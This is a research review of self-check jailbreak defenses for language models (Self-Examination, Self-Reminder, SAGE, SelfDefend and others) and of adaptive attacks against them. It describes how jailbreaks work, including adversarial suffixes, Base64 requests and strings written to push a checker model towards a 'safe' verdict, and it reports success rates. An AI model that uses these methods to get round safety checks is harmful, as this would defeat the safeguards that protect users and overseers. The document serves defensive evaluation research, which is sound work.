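# Do self-critique jailbreak defenses hold up against adaptive attackers?

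## How self-check defenses work and what an adaptive attacker can do

A self-check defense prompts a language model to judge whether a request, or a draft answer to it, is harmful before the user receives anything. Papers also call this self-critique, self-examination or self-evaluation. A developer can add the check without retraining the model that answers. The developer writes an instruction, adds a model call or lengthens an existing one, and withholds whatever is judged harmful. Papers that propose such checks often report that they reduce the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Researchers disagree about how much of that protection remains when the attacker knows about the check, can design attacks against it and can try many times.

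### Jailbreaks and why they work

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past those restrictions. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks among attacks by the system's own user, who needs only the ability to send prompts. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts an attack as successful if the attacker modifies a prompt that the model refuses and gets an on-topic answer to the original. One of its milder examples asks which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, refused the plain question but answered disguised versions of it.

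Wei and colleagues trace this to two failures of safety training, one of which they call competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two against the third. For example, a prompt can demand that the reply open with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because training penalizes refusing harmless instructions like this one. A refusal is then an improbable continuation, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful material.

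The other failure, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, large models learn Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, during pretraining, but their safety training probably contains few requests in that form, if any. A model can therefore read a Base64 request and follow it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain text. Attacks based on these two failures succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tried, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

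*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) addresses the second mechanism with compound attacks, based on the idea that techniques a model resists individually may succeed in combination.

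Some jailbreaks are templates that hide a request inside a story, a role or a programming task. Others are found by automated search. The best-known of these is the adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply or misjudge when added to a request. The search starts from arbitrary tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tries substitutions, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. The fastest versions use gradients to identify promising substitutions, which requires access to the model's weights. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. NIST notes that a suffix found on an open model can also work on a closed one, so keeping weights secret gives only partial protection.

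### Where the check sits

Developers already combine trained refusals with filters on a model's inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. A self-check is one such filter, made by prompting a language model. The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the checker is the model that gives the safety verdict. Both may be the same model in different roles. Designs differ in what the checker reads and which model gives the verdict.

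*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three options for what the self-check reads. For example, the user's input could be the stop-sign question with an adversarial suffix attached.

If the checker reads only the request, its prompt wraps the question and the suffix in an instruction to classify them. If it classifies them as harmful, the user gets a refusal and the generator never runs, so this arrangement uses the least compute. If it classifies them as safe, the generator answers and nothing checks the answer.

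*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed a checker that reads only the draft answer. If the suffix works and the generator writes a list of tools, the system puts that list into a fixed prompt and asks the checker whether the text is harmful. The user's suffix does not reach the checker directly, which Brown and colleagues suggest may make the checker harder to attack. However, the system has to generate a full draft that it may then discard, and the checker loses some context. For example, a list of saws and wrenches could look harmless without the user's question.

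A checker that reads both the prompt and the response has the most information to judge from, but it also has the most tokens to process, and its input includes the attacker's suffix from the prompt.

The verdict can come from a separate check, which is its own model call. In Phute and colleagues' design, the checker can be another instance of the model that wrote the draft; Brown and colleagues also pair generators with checkers from other model families. In a fused check, one model writes both verdict and answer in a single generation. The main example is SAGE, which Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*. SAGE places two blocks of instructions before the user's message. The first tells the model to examine the meaning of the request and then the structure of the task, in case an innocent-looking task carries a harmful request. The second tells it to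 refuse with a reason if either examination finds harm, and otherwise to help. Under SAGE, the stop-sign question, its suffix and the safety instructions are all in one prompt, and the model has to assess the question and respond to it in the same generation.

Fusing the check and the answer saves a call, but it also means that retrying a prompt can change the verdict. Models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a fused verdict is part of this random output, so each attempt redraws it along with the answer. They contrast SAGE with a design that has a separate "shadow" model do the check at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most probable token. Such a checker should return the same verdict each time it reads the same text. This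 advantage is weaker if the checker reads draft answers, because the drafts vary between attempts.

### The case for the check and the objection to it

All these designs rest on the idea that judging a text may be easier for a model than resisting it. A generator under attack must balance helpfulness against safety. That conflict largely disappears for a checker, because "harmful" is a perfectly cooperative answer to the question it is given. There is also no particular reason a suffix tuned to make a generator begin its answer with agreement would make a checker write "safe". Ding and colleagues built SAGE on the gap between judging and resisting after finding open models that classified jailbreak prompts as harmful and then complied with them. Brown and colleagues similarly conclude that the suffixes that broke a generator did not destroy the same model's ability to classify the request.

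The objection is that the checker is itself a language model, reading text that the attacker can influence. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2024) makes this precise. Given a prompt *p*, the generator produces a response *f*(*p*). The system returns *f*(*p*) if the checker outputs 0 for it, and a stock refusal if the checker outputs 1. When the checker is a model prompted to answer yes or no to whether the response is harmful, it outputs 0 whenever "No" is a more probable next token than "Yes". That comparison is as good a target for automated search as the generator's opening words were.

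Even if the checker never sees the request, an attacker can try to influence it by getting the generator to include text aimed at the checker in its response. Mangaokar and colleagues do this in two steps. They first search for a string that pushes the checker towards "No" whatever text follows it, and then get the generator to begin its answer with that string. Working in two steps avoids the need to run a gradient search through both models at once. A standard search cannot simply do that, because the checker needs the generator's finished response, and gradients do not pass through the long series of discrete token choices that produces it.

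NIST observes that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a checker can end up following instructions in the text it is supposed to examine. The agency also warns that model-based detectors are open to attack and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. Correlated failures seem likely when the checker uses the generator's own weights. If the checker is weaker than the generator, it can miss a harmful request written in an encoding that only the generator can read, which is why Wei and colleagues want safety mechanisms to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

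The attack may still be difficult, because a single input must now both elicit a harmful response and get past the self-check, and an input that does one well may do the other badly.

### Knowledge, feedback and attempts

Whether an attacker can do both jobs depends on their knowledge and capabilities. Security researchers state their assumptions about these, and about the attacker's goals, in a threat model (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). For self-checks, the most important assumptions are how much the attacker knows, what feedback they get and how many attempts they can make.

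The usual scale for how much an attacker knows about a defense comes from work on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied detectors for manipulated images and distinguished three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows the scheme but lacks the trained detector, and one who has its parameters. The same scale can be applied to self-checks. An unaware attacker designs a jailbreak for the generator alone. An attacker who knows the design knows what the checker reads and roughly what it is asked, and can practice on a copy built from an open model. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients through the checker. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they studied, in one case by combining the classifier and detector into a single function and attacking that.

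Attackers differ in the feedback they get after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see a model's internals, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only the final text. Even the last group learns something, because an answer means that the check passed. Brown and colleagues assume that their attacker, who can only send queries, can always infer the check's verdict.

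Brown and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited attempts. Zhang and colleagues allow up to *N* attempts per harmful request and count the attack as successful if any attempt works, so a defense that blocks nearly every attempt may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

A static test replays a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which simulates an attacker who is unaware of the check and learns nothing from failure. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack to beat it. Much published testing falls between the two. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run a generic search algorithm against a new defense without adjusting the algorithm to how the defense works. Such a search responds to feedback but may optimize the wrong thing, such as the generator's opening words when the checker is the obstacle. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an unaware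 attacker as a bare minimum that does not indicate how a defense will fare against later attacks.

### Why the attacker is assumed to know the design

The assumption that attackers know how a defense works goes back to at least 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, where they require that anything a defender keeps secret be easy to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system.

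The wording of a safety prompt meets the first condition better than the second. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A fused check seems especially exposed because its instructions are in the context of the model that writes to the user. A separate checker never writes to the user, so its exact wording should be harder to extract, though an attacker can still learn its verdicts. The general design of either kind of check is hardly secret, since Phute and colleagues print their prompt and Ding and colleagues released their code.

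These standards allow a defense to keep fresh randomness secret, as long as the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A self-check can therefore sample its verdict at random, but this gives little protection against an attacker who can submit the prompt again.

There is less agreement on how much more knowledge and access to give the attacker. For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Many evaluations also provide the weights. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), that setting is popular because it permits strong attacks, which give the most accurate measure of a defense. The same paper cautions that attackers with no constraints can usually bypass any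 defense, and that tests with them are more useful as sanity checks than as realistic threat models. An attack that needs the weights can show that the checker has a blind spot, but not whether a customer of a hosted chatbot, who does not have the weights, could find it.

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defense should not count as secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of commodity processors.

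### Two factors in one success rate

For a single attempt against a generator and a separate checker, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(generator complies) × P(checker passes the text, given compliance)

The order of the calls makes no difference. If the checker reads the request first, the first factor is the chance that the generator would comply if it received the request.

In a hypothetical example, an attack tuned only to the generator gets compliance 90% of the time, but the checker passes only 5% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05). A second attack, tuned to both, gets compliance 60% of the time and the checker passes 60% of those cases, so it succeeds 36% of the time (0.60 × 0.60). The second attack does worse against an unprotected model but is eight times as successful against the defended system. A static test built from the jailbreaks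 that work best on unprotected models will tend to contain attacks of the first kind.

Brown and colleagues measured this trade-off on the open model Vicuna-7B. A suffix tuned only to the generator made it comply with 95% of harmful requests, but a Vicuna checker that read the requests blocked all of them. With a suffix tuned to both the generator and the checker, the generator complied with only 81%, but 57% got through the whole pipeline. This implies that the checker passed about 70% of the requests that the generator would answer.

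The condition "given compliance" matters because a checker might miss 5% of harmful texts on average but a much larger share of those that have already gotten past the generator, if one disguise works on both models. Multiplying two separately measured averages would hide this correlated failure, which NIST warns about. It could also overstate the attacker's success, since a generator that complies fully may produce a draft so plainly harmful that the checker catches it more easily than usual.

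The product does not account for false refusals, which are harmless requests that the defense blocks. A checker that labels everything "harmful" reduces the second factor to zero but makes the system useless.

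## Defenders' tests against fixed collections of jailbreaks

Most of the evidence for self-checks comes from the researchers who designed them. Most of their tests are static, meaning that they replay jailbreaks that already worked on unprotected models. In these tests, self-checks often reduce attack success rates (ASRs) from 60% or 80% to a few percent, usually with little loss of ordinary performance.

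### Two early designs

LLM Self Defense has a model judge whether a finished draft is harmful. Later papers call it Self-Examination and use it as a baseline. Phute and colleagues tested it in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model, then had both models classify them.

When the question came after the text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each flagged 98% of their own harmful answers and all of the other's. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, but Llama 2 wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. Llama 2 did much worse when the question came before the text, flagging 42% of its own harmless answers, including answers to innocent requests such as how to open a spreadsheet.

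Phute and colleagues conclude that the check reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but they measured how often the checker detected answers that were already harmful. It missed one in 50, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%. The harmful answers may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers picked explicitly harmful ones by hand. They did this because Llama 2's jailbroken replies often sounded compliant but contained nothing dangerous. They also tried to include adversarial suffixes, but their search for them never converged. None of the attacks was designed to evade the checker, although other researchers later attacked this design directly.

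Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, proposed Self-Reminder, a lighter defense that places the user's message between two statements telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. This is not strictly a self-check, because the model never gives a verdict, but it closely resembles the fused check, and researchers routinely compare the two.

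Xie and colleagues took 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website, dropped two that needed manual editing, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against an unprotected ChatGPT. They combined each with ten malicious instructions to make 580 test cases. Self-Reminder reduced the average ASR from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, from 20% to 5% on GPT-4, and from 14% to 5% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers did not emphasize safety training, the ASR fell only from 87% to 70%. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder works only if training has already taught the model to behave safely.

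Xie and colleagues' selection rule makes the baseline demanding, but it also favors prompts that are good at beating the generator without a defense. Some of the prompts that still worked against the reminder gave very detailed instructions, and some told the model not to add warnings or not to remind the user that it was a responsible AI. The people who wrote them had probably never heard of Self-Reminder, but their prompts happened to contradict it. Xie and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, so their evidence doesn't come only from fixed prompts.

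### The gap between judging and answering

If a model can recognize a jailbreak but answers it anyway, a defense only has to make the model act on what it recognizes. Ding and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewords a harmful request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task, such as filling in a table. Each model classified the prompts in one run and responded to them in another. A GPT model judged whether the responses were harmful.

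| Model | Recognized the prompt as harmful | Gave a safe response | Recognized the prompt but responded harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models were better at recognizing the prompts than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama was worse at resisting them. The gap between recognition and resistance was also wide for DeepInception, an attack that asks for nested stories with the harmful material spread across them. Llama-3.1-8B recognized 100% of these prompts as harmful but resisted only 34%.

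Ding and colleagues looked for signs of this gap inside the models by comparing the internal representation of each prompt's last token. Plain harmful requests and harmless ones formed separate groups. Wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak moved it toward the harmless group, and adding an instruction to classify the prompt moved it back. They also deleted tokens from the prompts to see which most affected the output. When Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were classifying prompts, the 15 most influential tokens included about 33% of the original harmful request, compared with 16% when the models were answering. The output seems to depend more on the request itself when the task is to judge it.

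This is good evidence that self-checks can catch some jailbreaks that the generator would comply with. However, every prompt in the experiment came from an attack designed to make a generator comply, not to make a classifier label the prompt "harmless", so the experiment did not measure how wide the gap would be if the attacker targeted both. Even without such an attack, Llama-3.1-8B neither recognized nor safely handled 21% of the ReNeLLM prompts.

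### SAGE

Ding and colleagues designed SAGE to close the gap with a fused check. It has two blocks of instructions: the Discriminative Analysis Module, which instructs the model to examine the request, and the Discriminative Response Module, which instructs it to refuse or help accordingly. The model does not have to write out its analysis, so its verdict may show only in whether it refuses or answers. This also makes SAGE fast. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 5.6 seconds per request, compared with 14.4 for Self-Examination.

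The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and seven ways of disguising them:

- GCG adds an adversarial suffix found by a gradient search.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR has an attacking model revise its prompt after each failure.
- ReNeLLM rewords the request and nests it in another task.
- DeepInception uses a ready-made template of nested fiction.
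- GPTFuzzer supplies 77 templates, from which the researchers drew one at random for each request.
- CodeAttack turns the request into a programming problem.

Ding and colleagues define ASR as the share of responses that contain none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". They also had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table gives the average ASR over the seven attacks, with the average harm rating in parentheses.

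| Defense | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% (4.01) | 67% (3.68) | 57% (3.20) |
| Self-Reminder | 50% (3.06) | 43% (2.24) | 25% (1.77) |
| Self-Examination | 25% (1.67) | 29% (2.10) | 7% (1.18) |
| SAGE | 5% (1.28) | 1% (1.08) | 1% (1.06) |

SAGE did much better on both measures. Its remaining failures were mostly on Gemma, where 14% of PAIR prompts and 18% of GPTFuzzer prompts still succeeded.

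Self-Examination performed much worse here than in Phute and colleagues' original tests. On CodeAttack, it left an ASR of 86% with Gemma and 82% with Qwen. The harm ratings for those responses averaged 3.36 and 4.10, so missing refusal phrases cannot explain most of the failures. New attacks often defeated this check even though nobody had adapted them to it.

SAGE's headline result is an average defense success rate of 99% across six models. The three closed models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested against only two of the attacks, and SAGE reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all three. Goal Prioritization, a prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness and think before answering, also reached 0% on GPT-4o and Claude, so these results can't show which defense is stronger on those two models.

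Further experiments suggest that SAGE's instructions contribute to its defense. On ReNeLLM and CodeAttack prompts, removing the analysis module raised Gemma's average ASR from 0% to 84%, and removing the response module raised it to 87%. The effects were smaller for Qwen (28% and 58%) and Llama (35% and 15%). At least for Gemma and Qwen, recognizing harm was evidently not enough without an instruction about what to do next. The exact wording mattered little, since two versions rephrased by GPT-4o kept the average ASR at 4% or below.

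SAGE also largely preserved helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini answered 77% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without a defense and 80% with SAGE. Self-Examination reduced its score to 61%, and Ding and colleagues suggest that false refusals may explain the drop.

The SAGE paper describes no attack aimed at SAGE. It keeps the original papers' main settings for the automated methods and does not report running any search against a model with SAGE's instructions in place. It also sets the temperature to 0, which makes the results easy to reproduce but hides the variation between attempts that an attacker could exploit. Zhang and colleagues later broke SAGE in experiments that allowed repeated attempts.

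### Checks that rewrite or interrupt the answer

The defenses described so far either refuse or let the answer through. Other researchers have used the model's criticism to repair a harmful draft or to stop the model partway through writing it.

In *Break the Breakout*, Kim and Cho (2025) tested self-refine, in which the model writes an answer, describes what is wrong with it, and then rewrites it. They used 619 jailbreak prompts gathered from earlier studies, an online community and automated searches. One round reduced the ASR from 74% to 2% on Starling-7B and from 80% to 5% on Zephyr-7B, two open models with little safety training. Self-Reminder reduced it only to 49% and 64%, respectively.

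Most of the remaining failures occurred during the rewrite. The model criticized its answer correctly but then read the original jailbreak again and obeyed it. Kim and Cho fixed many of these cases by putting the jailbreak and the harmful draft into fields of a structured data format, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions. This lowered the ASR to 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr after one round.

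These figures should be discounted heavily because Kim and Cho use the same separately trained "cost model" to select harmful answers for refinement and to calculate the ASR. If the model wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe, that answer is not refined and also counts as a defensive success. When the loop runs several times, it stops as soon as the cost model scores the answer as safe. The experiment therefore shows that the models could rewrite answers until they passed this cost model, which is weaker than showing that the answers were safe. Kim and Cho also ran this comparison on a fixed collection of prompts, without recomputing them against the refining system.

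Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to improve the critic. The basic method is again to draft, criticize and rewrite. In one variant, a second model trained to evaluate text writes the criticism. In another, Gallego averages the weights of the two models,

θ_merged = ½ θ_original + ½ θ_critic,

and the merged model does all three steps. This avoids running two models, but it changes the weights of the model that answers, so it goes beyond a purely prompted check.

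The attacks combined jailbreaks collected from internet forums with AdvBench requests, and a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, judged the results. On Mistral-7B, ordinary self-critique reduced the attack success rate only from 91% to 79%. An external critic reduced it to 54%, and merging followed by self-critique reduced it to 21%. On the larger Mixtral-8x7B, the same three defenses reduced the rate from 70% to 10%, 4% and 0%. Merging alone left Mistral at 88% and raised Mixtral to 79%, so the benefit came from using the merged model to criticize and rewrite responses.

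The gap between 79% and 10% for the same self-critique prompts shows how much this kind of defense depends on the model. Gallego also fine-tuned Mistral on its own rewritten answers and tested it on jailbreak templates absent from its training data. The ASR was 6%, or 2% for the merged version. Unseen templates test generalization better than familiar ones, but these were still fixed in advance, and the result applies to a retrained model. Gallego leaves automatically generated jailbreaks to future work.

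Progressive Self-Reflection checks the model's output while the model is writing. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) pause the model every 32 tokens and insert a question, hidden from the user, about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. They then compare the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next token. If "harmful" is more probable, the system returns to the last point that passed the check and regenerates from there, or gives a safe fallback.

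The headline result for Llama-3.1-8B is a fall in ASR from 77.5% to 5.9% on HEx-PHI. In this test, the model's reply already starts with a harmful opening, which suits a check that reads the text produced so far. Against eight established jailbreak methods, the average ASR fell from 67% to 18%, even when the checks continued to the end of the answer. AutoDAN dropped from 73% to 0%, but CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as encrypted code, only dropped from 96% to 61%. On Qwen2.5-7B, a set of language-game prompts still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 96% without the defense.

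Phan and colleagues explain that the method can catch only what the underlying model recognizes as harmful, so checking more often does not help if the model fails to recognize a disguised answer. They took their attacks from a public library and do not say whether they recomputed them against the defended model. If they did not, the 18% figure applies to attackers who did not know about the pauses.

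*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas. The model first summarizes the user's intent and refuses anything clearly harmful. If the request passes, the model drafts an answer, analyzes it and gives it a risk score from 0 to 1. The system returns the draft if it scores below 0.3, refuses the request if it scores above 0.7, and otherwise has the model rewrite the draft.

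Zhao and colleagues tested SafeBehavior on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with five kinds of attack, whose ASRs without a defense ranged from 16% to 84%. SafeBehavior reduced the ASR to 0% for every attack except Papillon, an automated search for stealthy prompts, which still succeeded 5% of the time on Qwen and 8% on Mistral. When they tested each stage separately, analyzing the draft worked best, with an average ASR of 3%, compared with 6% for the intent check and 10% for rewriting. The paper's threat model allows an attacker to write any prompt, but the five attacks in the main test are much narrower, and Zhao and colleagues do not report redesigning any of them to get past the three stages.

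### What replayed attacks can establish

Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably copy a prompt from a website or forum, and static tests represent these attackers quite well. The collections used by Xie and colleagues and by Gallego came from such places, and a defense that stops these prompts without refusing ordinary requests is useful. Static tests can also reveal that a defense is weak, as Ding and colleagues' results did for Self-Examination on CodeAttack.

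The results are harder to turn into a general estimate of protection because attacks with the same name can differ in strength between papers. Against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, GCG had an ASR of 22% in Ding and colleagues' test and 74% in Phan and colleagues'. Against Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN had an ASR of 94% in Ding and colleagues' test and 27% in Phan and colleagues'. The two groups generated and scored their attacks differently, so a defense that lowers GCG's ASR to 5% in one paper may have been tested against a much weaker version than a defense in another.

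The prompts within a collection can also be very similar. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defense that starts with no rules. When it detects a successful jailbreak, it writes a rule describing the prompt's structure and applies that rule to later requests. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, after a first batch of 20 prompts from an attack family, the ASR fell close to zero on the following batches. Hu and Hooi present this as evidence that their rules generalize, and they report that the defense also withstood an attack designed to avoid triggering the rules. But the rapid drop in ASR also suggests that hundreds of prompts from one family may test little more than whether a defense can recognize one prompt structure.

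Jailbreaks in a fixed collection also become less effective on newer models, some more than others. In Hu and Hooi's tests without a defense, CodeChameleon drew harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B in 57% of cases and from Llama-3.1-8B in 58%, but from Gemini in only 5%. ReNeLLM still succeeded on Gemini in 29% of cases. If an old attack barely works on an undefended new model, a low attack success rate with a self-check mostly reflects the model's own improved resistance.

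The largest limitation remains that nobody selected these prompts for their ability to pass the check. Zhao and colleagues also tested Siege, an attack that responds to feedback, which allows a partial comparison. In Siege, an attacking model conducts a conversation over several turns and writes each new prompt in light of the replies so far. Against Self-Examination, the five other attacks had succeeded in 0% to 28% of cases, while Siege succeeded in 74% after one round and 96% after three. After three rounds, Siege's success rate was 72% against Self-Reminder and 14% against SafeBehavior. The high first-round figures mean that Siege was a stronger attack from the start, so feedback explains only part of the difference. Siege was also a general-purpose attack, not one designed to target the checker.

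## Defenders' tests against attacks aimed at their own checker

Siege revised its prompts after each reply, but it wasn't designed to deceive a checker. A few of the researchers who proposed self-checks have deliberately attacked their own checkers. In some of these tests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by only a few percentage points, but in one, the checker stopped no attacks.

### One suffix for two models

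Brown and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and added a suffix that a gradient search had tuned to the generator. Without a defense, Vicuna-7B complied with 95% of the requests, Mistral-7B with 89% and Llama 2 with 45%. The researchers then added a checker that read the request, the answer, or both and was prompted to label the text as safe or unsafe. They tried Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 as checkers, and nearly every combination brought the attack success rate close to zero. However, the checkers also rejected most harmless requests that carried a tuned suffix.

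For the adaptive test, they searched for a suffix that would make the generator comply and also make the checker write "safe". They built it in three ways. The "split" version gave half of the tokens to each model. The "alternating" version tuned the whole suffix for one model and then the other, in turn. The "combined" version minimized a weighted sum of two losses,

L = αL_G + βL_E,

where L_G measures how far the generator is from starting a compliant answer and L_E how far the checker is from a verdict of "safe". The generator's loss had three times the weight of the checker's.

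These suffixes cannot reach a checker that reads only the answer. To attack such a checker, Brown and colleagues prompted the generator to answer the request and then copy a string tuned to the checker. Vicuna followed the copying instruction 82% of the time. It usually failed because it refused the request or ran out of space before it reached the string. Mangaokar and colleagues' attack works similarly but puts the string at the start of the answer.

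The table shows the results with Vicuna as both generator and checker.

| Checker reads | Attack | Generator complied | Got through the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Tuned to generator only | 95% | 0% |
| Request | Split suffix | 61% | 59% |
| Request | Alternating suffix | 40% | 18% |
| Request | Combined suffix | 81% | 57% |
| Answer | Tuned to generator only | 95% | 0% |
| Answer | Copied string | 67% | 67% |
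| Both | Tuned to generator only | 95% | 3% |
| Both | Split suffix | 57% | 49% |
| Both | Alternating suffix | 30% | 2% |
| Both | Combined suffix | 43% | 21% |
| Both | Copied string | 80% | 21% |

Hiding the user's message from the checker did not protect it. The answer-only setup had the highest attack success rate, and its checker let through every harmful answer the generator wrote. Showing the checker both the message and the answer worked better, perhaps because the attacker's string then had to outweigh an openly harmful request as well as a harmful answer.

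GPT-4 was a much stronger checker. Brown and colleagues attacked it only in the arrangement where it read both texts, and at most 10% of requests got through. However, they could not run a gradient search on GPT-4 because its weights are secret. The generator complied at exactly the same rates in the GPT-4 and Vicuna tests, which suggests that the researchers reused the suffixes tuned to Vicuna. If so, the 10% measures how well an attack on a small open checker transfers to a larger closed one, and an attack developed against GPT-4 itself might do better.

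### How much of the drop survives

In the static test, the request-only check cut the share of requests that got through from 95% to 0%. Against the split suffix, 59% got through, a reduction of 36 percentage points, or 38% of the reduction in the static test.

Aiming the suffix at both models weakened the attack on the generator, which accounts for 34 of the 36 points in that remaining drop. With the split suffix, Vicuna complied with 61% of requests instead of 95%. The checker's blocking accounts for only the other 2 points. The table gives the same calculation for the most successful adaptive attack on each arrangement.

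| Checker | Static drop | Surviving drop | Share that survives | From lower compliance | From blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, reading requests | 95 points | 36 points | 38% | 34 points | 2 points |
| Vicuna, reading answers | 95 points | 28 points | 29% | 28 points | 0 points |
| Vicuna, reading both | 92 points | 46 points | 50% | 38 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4, reading both | 95 points | 85 points | 89% | 52 points | 33 points |

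The combined suffix had nearly the same overall result as the split suffix against the request-only check, but for different reasons. It left a drop of 38 points, 14 from lower compliance and 24 from blocking.

With Vicuna as checker, most of the protection that survived the strongest attacks came from the difficulty of achieving two goals with one input. The defense creates this difficulty, since an attacker facing an undefended Vicuna would not have to achieve both. But the protection is fragile, because a better way to search for suffixes could bring compliance back towards 95% without any change in the checker.

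The results for Llama 2 show that the starting point matters too. Brown and colleagues joined suffixes tuned to the generator to suffixes tuned to the checker, without further tuning. Three such pairs got 44%, 35% and 20% of requests through a system in which Llama 2 checked itself. The best pair made the generator comply with 66% of requests, so the check still blocked a third of the harmful answers. Comparing that pair's 44% with the 45% that the original suffix achieved on Llama 2 with no defense understates the check's effect, because the original suffix was evidently not the strongest attack on the model.

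Brown and colleagues conclude that even in the worst case, a system with the check has a lower ASR than an undefended generator. Their main results support this, at least for the attacks they tried. They acknowledge that these "are not the strongest possible attacks against this defense", and say they meant only to show that adding a checker does not make a model less safe.

The attacks could have been stronger. Each suffix had to work on all 100 requests, whereas a real attacker could tune one to a single request, or try several and keep whichever worked. The copying attack also sometimes did worse than the ordinary suffix, which targeted only the generator. When OpenAI's moderation tool checked the answers instead of Vicuna, the copying attack got 67% through, compared with 86% for the ordinary suffix.

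These tests also assume that the attacker has the weights of both models, which a gradient search requires, while the paper's threat model allows only queries. That assumption is realistic if the defender uses open models such as Vicuna and the attacker can guess which ones, because the attacker can then prepare the suffix offline.

### A checker that runs in parallel

SelfDefend started as a check that used only prompting. In *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using one adversarial suffix, one template, one translated request and one harmless prompt. Both models identified the harmful requests and passed the harmless one. The researchers left testing against attackers who know about the defense to future work, and warned that such attackers might try to give the checker instructions.

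*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) developed the design and tested it at scale. The system sends each request to the generator and to a "shadow" model at the same time. The generator begins its answer, but the system holds the text back until the shadow model responds. If the shadow model outputs "No", meaning it found nothing harmful, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the shadow model quotes or describes the harmful part, and the system refuses, giving that as the reason. Because "No" is so short, the check usually adds no delay. In three of the four prompted configurations, more than 95% of ordinary requests had none.

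In this "shadow" design, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with SAGE, the checker reads only the request. Wang and colleagues wrote two prompts for it. With the direct prompt, the checker identifies which part of the request might violate the model's safety policies. With the intent prompt, it summarizes what the user really wants and then judges the summary. The intent prompt is meant for attacks that never state the harmful goal openly, such as those that split it into innocent-looking pieces.

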